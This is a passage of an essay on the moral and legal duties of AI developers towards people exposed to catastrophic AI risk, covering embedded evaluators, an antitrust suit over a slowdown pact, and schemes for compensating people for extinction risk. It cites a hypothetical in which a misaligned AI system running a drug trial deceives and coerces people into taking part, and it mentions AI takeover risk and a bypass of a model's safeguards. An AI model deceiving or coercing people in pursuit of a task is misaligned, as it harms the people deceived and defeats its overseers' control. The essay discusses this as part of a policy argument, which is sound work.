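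The only step in the September plan that Anthropic took on its own was to admit embedded evaluators. These are outside experts with employee-like access who check whether the company follows its safety commitments and report incidents. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reports that OpenAI promised to match this, and Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors work for an authority that can order a bank to change what it does. An evaluator from METR can report that a training run is unsafe but cannot end it.

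A developer could fulfil the duty without waiting for a law by signing a contract that gives an independent body a veto over each major training run. It could also support legislation that gives a public authority the same power over every company. Amodei has moved some way towards supporting such legislation. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June he wanted the government to be able to block dangerous deployments, and his November principles would extend the law to speed limits on AI that improves AI.

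Companies find it harder to submit to a decision they disagree with. In June, the White House used export controls to shut down two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, because someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to *AI #173*, an issue of Mowshowitz's newsletter, officials complained that when they phoned Amodei, he explained why he saw no need for a shutdown instead of carrying one out. A company may argue with a regulator and still obey it. But Amodei's reaction shows why a regulator's decisions have to be legally binding, since the company that built a model will often be the last to agree that it is dangerous.

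### Whether the lawsuit stands in the way

Developers that want to slow down together face a legal obstacle. On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, accusing them of breaching the Sherman Act, America's main antitrust law, by agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The consumers want triple damages and an order to end the alleged agreement.

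The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as the offer and Altman's response two days later as the acceptance, and they use no leaked documents. Amodei had written that companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety conversations, and Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for one. The plaintiffs argue that the companies therefore knew the legal risk and went ahead. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

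In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) warns that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated pause that Anthropic had suggested in June. A good motive may not be enough of a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding on the ground that low prices led to unsafe buildings. The court held that competitors could not justify such a restraint by arguing that competition itself was dangerous.

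But the law covers agreements, and a company that stops training on its own, shelves a model or publishes its risk estimate has made no agreement. American courts also generally protect competitors who jointly ask the government for a new law. The lawsuit therefore threatens only private deals between rivals and leaves nearly all of the duties untouched. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) goes further and calls the industry's request for an exemption a ruse.

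*Coordinated Pausing*, an older proposal published by GovAI, describes four ways developers might pause when a model shows dangerous capabilities. They could pause voluntarily under public pressure, by agreement with one another, through a shared auditor whose findings bind them all, or because the law requires it. The agreement and the shared auditor are most exposed to a suit like this one, since public pressure and legislation don't require a pact between developers.

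### Shareholders and rivals

Developers also owe something to their shareholders, who invested expecting a profit, but they are entitled only to profits from what the company may permissibly do. A promise to one person cannot create a duty to wrong another. A man who promises his brother a stolen car does not then have to steal one. Anthropic's investors had also read, or could have read, a prospectus that warned of existential risk.

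The law is not much of an obstacle either. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people the company affects. Directors of ordinary companies also have wide discretion over which products to build. Investors may not object. Parekh writes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news that it would delay its next model, though one morning's prices are weak evidence that shareholders would accept a three-year delay.

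A more serious obstacle is that rivals would not stop, so a careful company's departure might leave people less safe. Suppose a man helps to fell a tree that pins a cyclist to the road and is too heavy for him to lift. He has to shout for help rather than go home, and he has more reason to do so than a passer-by because he helped to bring the tree down.

A developer that really can't make people safer by stopping has a duty to bring about the conditions in which it could. Publishing an essay in favour of coordination is a start, but it would do better to say publicly exactly which rivals would have to stop before it did, and how anyone could check that they had. It would also have to support laws that bind it as well as its competitors, and not try to weaken them in private.

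By this measure the developers have done something. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, relays a report that Altman talked to his staff about a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals. In November Jakub Pachocki proposed common limits that developers would commit not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. He would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic's models break words into more pieces than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity and would make them look closer to any fixed limit. Measuring per character would remove most of that difference. The proposal's more important weakness is that it commits OpenAI to nothing until others join.

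A company also can't indefinitely substitute seeking coordination for stopping. If it has spent several years asking for an agreement while building ever more dangerous systems, it has left the original wrong unremedied and kept committing new ones.

### Safety work as repair

Research that makes a company's own models safer does not count as amends, even if developers present it that way, because the company already owes that work. In the same way, a driver whose bad brakes endanger pedestrians already owes them the repair.

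Research that makes other companies' models safer is different because it can offset the risk a company creates. An AI catastrophe would reach everyone, so a company that makes a rival's system safer lowers the risk to the same people its own work endangers. By contrast, if a factory poisons one village and cleans the water of another, the first village still has a complaint. Amodei claims that Anthropic can make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be if the company didn't exist, because rivals adopt its published methods and copy its practices to compete for staff.

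Suppose, with invented figures, that a company's models and its effect on the race add three percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, while its published research removes four. The company's existence then lowers the risk by one point, so premise 2 of the charge fails and the company would have nothing to repair. If its research removes only two points, the company still adds one, and the wrong continues on a smaller scale.

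It is hard to weigh the benefits against the harms honestly. Amodei admits that being ahead also "accelerates the field". Some safety research also makes AI more commercially useful, as training on human feedback did for chatbots. The company claiming credit for the benefits must also estimate both the benefits and the harms.

Safety work could become real repair once a company had stopped. The company could then use its expert staff, its computing power, which would be considerable, and models that Amodei calls "an almost endless gold mine of insight" to reduce the danger it had helped to create. He says the richness of today's models is a reason why extra time would now be useful, and it is at least as good a reason to study them before building the next one.

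### The governments that allow it

Governments can intervene when they want to. Besides shutting down the two Claude models, the Trump administration asked OpenAI in June to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with access approved customer by customer, as Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*. These cases concerned security, but they make it difficult for the American government to say that it cannot control the pace of AI development.

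A government that knowingly leaves people exposed to a deadly danger can wrong them too. In 1993, two years after experts had warned the authorities, a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul killed 39 people in the slum beside it. The European Court of Human Rights held in 2004 that Turkey had violated the right to life by failing to act. The moral reasoning also applies to a danger that has not yet killed anyone, because the authorities' failure began when they ignored the warning, although the case concerned residents who had died and the court has no jurisdiction over American authorities.

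Governments also owe something to foreigners. After fumes from a Canadian smelter damaged farms in Washington State, an international tribunal ruled in 1941 that no state may let its territory be used to cause serious injury by fumes in another. By analogy, the United States would owe the farmer some protection from the AI companies it hosts, even though she can't vote there. It could begin by making the companies' commitments to slow down legally binding and by seeking an agreement with China.

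None of this reduces what the developers owe. If a landlord ignores a gas leak and the city's inspector ignores it too, the tenants have a complaint against both, and the landlord still has to turn off the gas.

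## Whether people could be compensated for the exposure itself

Any compensation for the risk of human extinction from AI has to be paid beforehand, when nobody knows whether they will lose anything. When a company's lorry runs a man over, the company pays him or his family afterwards, but after an extinction there would be no company to pay, no court to order the payment and no family to receive it.

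Survivable disasters raise a milder version of the problem. The law professor Gabriel Weil points out in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that even if humans stayed in control and the courts still worked, the damage might bankrupt the companies responsible and exceed any plausible insurance policy. So a developer can expect to pay in full for small accidents but only in part for the largest ones.

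### Justified acts that leave a debt

Someone can owe compensation without having acted wrongly. The philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a hiker caught in a blizzard who breaks into a locked cabin, eats the absent owner's food and burns his furniture to keep warm. She is permitted to do this to save her life, but she still owes him for what she used. McCarthy thinks someone who takes a neighbour's medicine to survive likewise has to pay for it, and that the best explanation for this duty is that he infringed the neighbour's right.

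If the same holds for risk, developers could show that the benefits of AI justify the danger and still owe money to the people they endanger. But the hiker's debt is for what she used up. If sparks from her fire might also have burned the cabin down but didn't, few owners would charge her for that risk. Feinberg's case shows that a justified act can leave a debt for a loss, but not that a danger that never materializes is a loss.

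### Paying everyone at risk

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick considers three ways a society could treat an act that might violate someone's rights. It could forbid the act and punish people who do it even if they hurt nobody. It could permit the act on condition that people who do it pay anyone they actually hurt. Or it could permit the act on condition that they pay everyone they put at risk.

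Paying only the injured is much cheaper to administer, but it works badly for deaths. Nozick suggests that if nothing can compensate a person for dying, the next best thing may be to pay everyone who faced the risk. He also describes a scheme in which the law promises a large sum to the estate of anyone killed, and people sell their rights to that sum to a company so they can spend the proceeds while alive. This might work for factory accidents, but nobody would buy a right to collect after extinction, so for AI the remaining choices are to forbid the act or to pay everyone.

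Nozick gives several reasons for not letting people do whatever they like to others as long as they pay compensation. One is the fear this would cause. Suppose a man hears that somebody may break his arm next month and will pay him $2,000 if it happens. He might think $2,000 is fair compensation for a broken arm and still spend the month afraid. If nobody breaks his arm, he gets nothing for that fear.

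Another reason is that a developer that paid only full compensation would keep the entire gain from the gamble. Nozick calls a payment "full compensation" if it is just enough to leave the victim no worse off, and "market compensation" if it equals what the victim would have obtained by bargaining beforehand. Paying only full compensation would treat the people at risk as if they had bargained and settled for the least they would accept.

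Nozick also asks whether society owes compensation to people it bars from risky activities. He thinks that someone barred from driving because of epilepsy has a claim to help with paying for taxis, since driving is an ordinary part of life and this driver might never have hurt anyone. But a man stopped from playing Russian roulette on others has no such claim, and neither does a factory whose neighbours forbid a very risky process. A government that halted dangerous AI training would presumably owe the developers no compensation either.

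### The promise to pay later

McCarthy (1996), in *Liability and Risk*, argues that liability should depend on imposing a risk, whether or not harm follows. He describes two ways to compensate someone for a risk. If a person faces a one-in-ten chance of losing $100, the person responsible can give them $10 now or guarantee to pay them $100 only if the loss occurs. McCarthy calls the guarantee the Natural Lottery Rule. It leaves the person no worse off however things turn out, so the guarantee itself is the compensation, and motorists would not have to send money to every pedestrian they pass.

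The guarantee is also much more practical than direct payment. For a risk of 1 in 10,000, direct payment would require ten thousand payments for every one the guarantee required. The guarantee doesn't require anyone to know the probability, which would be a great advantage with AI. On McCarthy's theory, motorists who will pay for any injuries they cause have already compensated the pedestrians they pass.

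But a guarantee of compensation is worthless if nobody could honour it. Handfield and Pisciotta, in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, discuss McCarthy's example of Jones, a hospital visitor whom scientists accidentally expose to radiation, slightly raising her chance of an incurable cancer. If she develops it, no sum will make up for her death, but she might have accepted the small risk beforehand for a reasonable payment. The scientists can therefore do more for her by paying at once. A risk of extinction puts everyone alive in Jones's position. If McCarthy is right, developers owe them direct payments now.

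The legal scholar Christopher Schroeder made a related case in 1990 for holding people liable for increasing risks. He thought it unfair to judge people by information they lacked when they acted. Two hunters who fire equally carelessly towards a stranger have done the same thing, even if only one bullet hits. Handfield and Pisciotta describe a similar scheme, in which everyone who imposes a risk owes a contribution equal to the harm they can expect to cause, and the money goes to whoever is hurt. In their example, each of ten drivers exposes each of the others to a 5% chance of a $200 injury, and so owes nine contributions of $10. The drivers' contributions total $900, which equals the average cost of the group's injuries.

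Such a scheme works when many accidents happen separately, so that the contributions of lucky drivers pay for the injuries caused by unlucky ones. A single gamble on superintelligence allows no such pooling. At a 10% risk, the fund would hold a tenth of the possible loss. It would be unnecessary if all went well, far too small if an AI takeover killed half of humanity, and useless after an extinction. Schroeder's approach can help decide how much developers should pay, but the money would still have to go to people who had not been hurt.

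### Whether exposure alone creates a debt

Goldberg and Zipursky (2002), in *Unrealized Torts*, argue that the law should not compensate people merely for being at risk. In their view, negligence law imposes duties to take care not to injure people, not duties to avoid creating risks, so someone who has suffered no injury has no completed claim. They also deny that a heightened risk of illness is itself a harm that calls for damages.

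They think courts should compensate fear, if at all, only when it comes from an objective threat of physical harm or disease. They also defend orders that make a defendant fund medical monitoring, so that doctors can catch a disease early. They see these orders as help before an injury rather than damages for one, which explains why courts hesitate to award a lump sum that people could spend on something else.

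Adar and Perry find the ordinary rule unjust because it leaves the wronged person with "no redress beyond praying that the risk does not materialize". They would let people at unreasonable risk ask for injunctions, punitive damages or damages based on the risk itself. Their argument seems especially strong for extinction, which would leave nobody to sue, whereas a pedestrian endangered by a driver can at least sue if the car later hits him.

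It is still hard to say what the farmer, who never knew of the danger, would be compensated for. McCarthy would answer that her prospects were worse in 2026, and that a payment then could have improved them. Handfield and Pisciotta add that she could be owed something for the exposure even if it did not harm her, as long as it wronged her. This is a reasonable answer, but it makes the timing of the payment important. By her ninetieth birthday the danger would be over, and a payment would look more like an apology than compensation.

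Medical monitoring may be a better model than damages. Developers could pay independent experts to monitor for signs of danger, which would probably do more for the farmer's safety than a small cheque. This would lower her risk but would not compensate her for the risk that remained.

### The sums

Economists price small risks by looking at what people accept in exchange for them. Suppose 10,000 workers each take an extra $1,000 a year to do a job that has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of killing them. On average, one of them dies each year, and together they receive $10 million. That total is the value of a statistical life. If it applied to AI, the payment would be

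payment per person = per-person risk × value of a statistical life

If each person faces a 10% risk of death and a life is valued at $10 million, developers would owe each person $1 million, or $8.2 quadrillion for 8.2 billion people. The world produces roughly $120 trillion a year, so the total would equal about 68 years of global output. Printing the money would not solve this, because it would not create any more houses or food for people to buy.

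If the risk were 1 in 10,000 and each life were valued at $1 million, a lower figure that allows for lower incomes in most of the world, the payment would be $100 per person, or $820 billion in total. The industry could conceivably afford that. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* cites a report that put big American technology companies' spending on AI in 2026 at more than $700 billion.

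| Per-person risk | At $1 million per life | At $10 million per life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $100 each, $820 billion in total | $1,000 each, $8.2 trillion in total |
| 1 in 100 | $10,000 each, $82 trillion in total | $100,000 each, $820 trillion in total |
| 1 in 10 | $100,000 each, $820 trillion in total | $1 million each, $8.2 quadrillion in total |

Developers could afford to compensate people for the exposure only if the risk were about as low as Yann LeCun's upper limit, and at that level they also have their best case for owing nothing. If the risk is as high as Evan Hubinger or Paul Christiano has stated, nobody could afford the compensation.

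### Large risks and unequal incomes

One million dollars each is also too low. The formula assumes that a risk a thousand times larger calls for a payment a thousand times larger. If that were true, $10 million would compensate someone for certain death, but hardly anyone would accept it, since they would not be alive to spend it.

Jones's idea that well-being has a ceiling shows how quickly money stops working. Suppose the best life that money can buy scores 100, death scores 0, and a comfortable person's life already scores 95. If this person faces a 10% chance of death, even unlimited wealth gives an expected score of only

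0.9 × 100 = 90

No payment can make up for the loss. In this example, money could compensate for a risk of at most 5%. Somebody whose life scores 80 could in principle accept the 10% risk, but only for a payment that raised the score to about 89.

The result is unfair because the method assigns a lower value to poor people's lives. Suppose the value of a statistical life is $10 million for an American office worker and $200,000 for the farmer. For the same 10% risk, the American would get $1 million and the farmer $20,000. The farmer's figure is low because she has little money to spend on her own safety, not because she minds dying any less. For a company using these figures, endangering people like her would be fifty times cheaper.

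Paying everyone the same amount would be fairer. At $1 million per life, each person would get $100,000, which is five times the farmer's previous payment but only a tenth of the American's, so the American could complain that it doesn't compensate her. Equal payment still seems better than giving developers a discount for endangering the poor, but no single payment can both treat people equally and leave each of them as well off as before.

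### Damages and compulsory insurance

Weil has the most detailed proposal for making developers pay for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, he imagines an AI system running a trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and some of them fall ill and sue. The system's misalignment does only limited harm, but its developer could not have known beforehand that the harm would be limited. Weil argues that the court should add punitive damages for the catastrophe that might have happened instead.

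If training and releasing the system carried a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, the developer would pay a millionth of the value of extinction, divided among all such cases. Each plaintiff's share would be

S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

N is the expected harm that nobody could compensate. C_P is the plaintiff's ordinary damages, and C_T is the total harm for which the developer could expect to pay ordinary damages. E_P measures how much precautions against this plaintiff's kind of injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe, and E_A is the average of that measure across all injuries.

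At $10 million per life, the extinction of 8.2 billion people would cost $82 quadrillion. N would be one-millionth of that, or $82 billion, about what Anthropic raised from its share sale. Suppose one patient suffered $1 million of the $100 million in ordinary harm. If precautions against that injury would do as much as average to prevent a catastrophe, the patient would receive 1% of N, or $820 million, in punitive damages. If they would do only a fifth as much, the patient would receive $164 million.

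None of this money would go to the farmer. Weil would base the damages on the danger to everyone but award them only to the few people the system injured. This makes sense because his purpose is to deter developers, and a developer cares more about how much it pays than about who receives the money.

The deterrent also has a limit. If each life is valued at $10 million, a system with more than about a 1 in 41,000 chance of causing extinction would cost a $2 trillion company everything it has. Making the system more dangerous than that would not increase the amount the company could pay.

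Weil acknowledges that the scheme would work poorly if catastrophes came without smaller incidents first. Developers might also learn to prevent small incidents without making a catastrophe much less likely, so his formula gives weight to precautions that do both. American courts currently reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct and have no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened, so he thinks legislation is the likelier route. A piece published by the Institute for Law & AI also concedes that courts could not sensibly hold a leading developer liable for harm that results when its progress makes rivals hurry.

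Weil would also apply strict liability, under which developers would pay for the harm their systems cause even if they had been careful. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. Ramakrishnan prefers to keep the ordinary negligence test, partly because it takes account of AI's benefits to other people. He also warns that fear of lawsuits may discourage developers from investigating and disclosing dangers, and concludes that liability can't replace regulation in advance.

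Weil's plan also requires insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. A company could train or release a model only if it persuaded an insurer to sell it a policy it could afford. This would give a more cautious party a say in the decision. The United States already has a similar rule for nuclear power. Operators must carry about $500 million of insurance for each site, and if an accident costs more, the whole industry shares the excess up to a total of roughly $16 billion.

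Insurance would help people who survived an accident, and on McCarthy's theory a reliable policy would compensate everyone else for the risk of that accident. But an insurer that cared only about profit would charge a developer for the risk of a cyberattack or a failed AI takeover and nothing for the risk that everybody dies, since nobody would be left to make a claim.

### A share of the proceeds

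Other proposals would pay people if AI succeeds. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford proposed a windfall clause, under which AI companies would bind themselves in advance to give away part of any extraordinary profits. In one illustration, a company would give nothing from profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above 10%. At today's world output, a company with yearly profits of $2 trillion would give away about $171 billion, or $21 per person.

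The purpose is to spread the benefits of AI, not to compensate people for the danger. People would get the money only if they survived, which seems backwards for compensation. But a legally binding promise of a large share would improve the farmer's prospects now, which is what McCarthy's theory requires of compensation for a risk. At a 10% risk of extinction, the promise would have to pay her about $1.11 million if extinction were avoided to be worth $1 million to her now. Paying everyone that amount would cost $9.1 quadrillion, or 76 years of world output at today's level. If AI made the economy fifty times larger, as in Jones's example, it would cost about a year and a half of output.

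A share of the proceeds may therefore be the only payment that could be large enough. It would still do little for somebody whose life money can hardly improve, or for the farmer if she died before the growth arrived. Developers also couldn't count the same gains both as the benefit that justifies the gamble and as compensation for it.

The promise would have to be hard to withdraw. In 2019 OpenAI capped its early investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and any profit above that was to go to its non-profit. It abolished the cap when it restructured in 2025, leaving the non-profit with about a quarter of the shares. Those shares may be worth a great deal, but the farmer has no claim on them, and she had none on the profits above the cap either.

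Public wealth funds would give people such a claim. In 2021 Sam Altman proposed an American fund that would each year collect 2.5% of the value of large companies, paid in shares, and 2.5% of the value of private land. He thought that within a decade it could pay every American adult about $13,500 a year. But Americans would have this claim as citizens, not because they are exposed to danger. The farmer would get nothing, although she runs the same risk as an American.

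Founders' giving pledges are further still from compensation. Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. This is generous. The best health charities can save a life for roughly $5,000, so about $4 billion might save 820,000 people, as many as the expected deaths from a 1 in 10,000 risk of extinction. But those people would mostly be children in places with malaria, and the farmer might not benefit. The founders also choose whom to help, whereas someone who owes a debt has to pay the person they owe, even if a stranger is more deserving.

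### Whether payment buys permission

Suppose a rich man plays Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger, with one bullet in ten chambers, and leaves $1 million on the bedside table. The stranger may keep the money and still feel that the man had no right to do it. If payment made the act permissible, anyone rich enough could do the same. Nozick makes this objection when he writes that a system that permits violations for a price uses people as means.

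*Theories of Compensation* (2009) describes compensation differently, as righting "what would otherwise count as wrongful injuries", and includes the payments governments make when they take private property. If the state needs a strip of the farmer's land for a railway, it can take the land without her agreement, provided it pays her fairly. Most people accept this, at least when the project serves the public and a court can check the price.

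When a state takes a farmer's land and compensates her, its power to take the land doesn't come from the payment. A railway company that seized the land would be stealing, even if it sent her a generous cheque. AI developers are more like the railway company, because no public authority has decided that the world should take this risk in return for payment. The farmer could also use the state's money to buy another field, but no amount of money could replace her life if she were killed.

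Payment can also change how people think about what they are doing. The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied Israeli nurseries that began to fine parents for collecting their children late. More parents came late, apparently because they now saw the extra time as something they could buy. The fines were small, and executives who fear extinction are in a very different position from those parents. But a developer that had sent everyone $100 might well feel freer to carry on.

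The objection shows that paying people does not entitle a developer to continue, but the developer may still owe them money. The hiker would treat the cabin's owner worse if she left without paying, and a company that imposed a risk without justification can hardly owe less than she does. If developers pay people for the exposure, they should therefore not ask for anything in return, such as a promise to stop objecting or not to sue.
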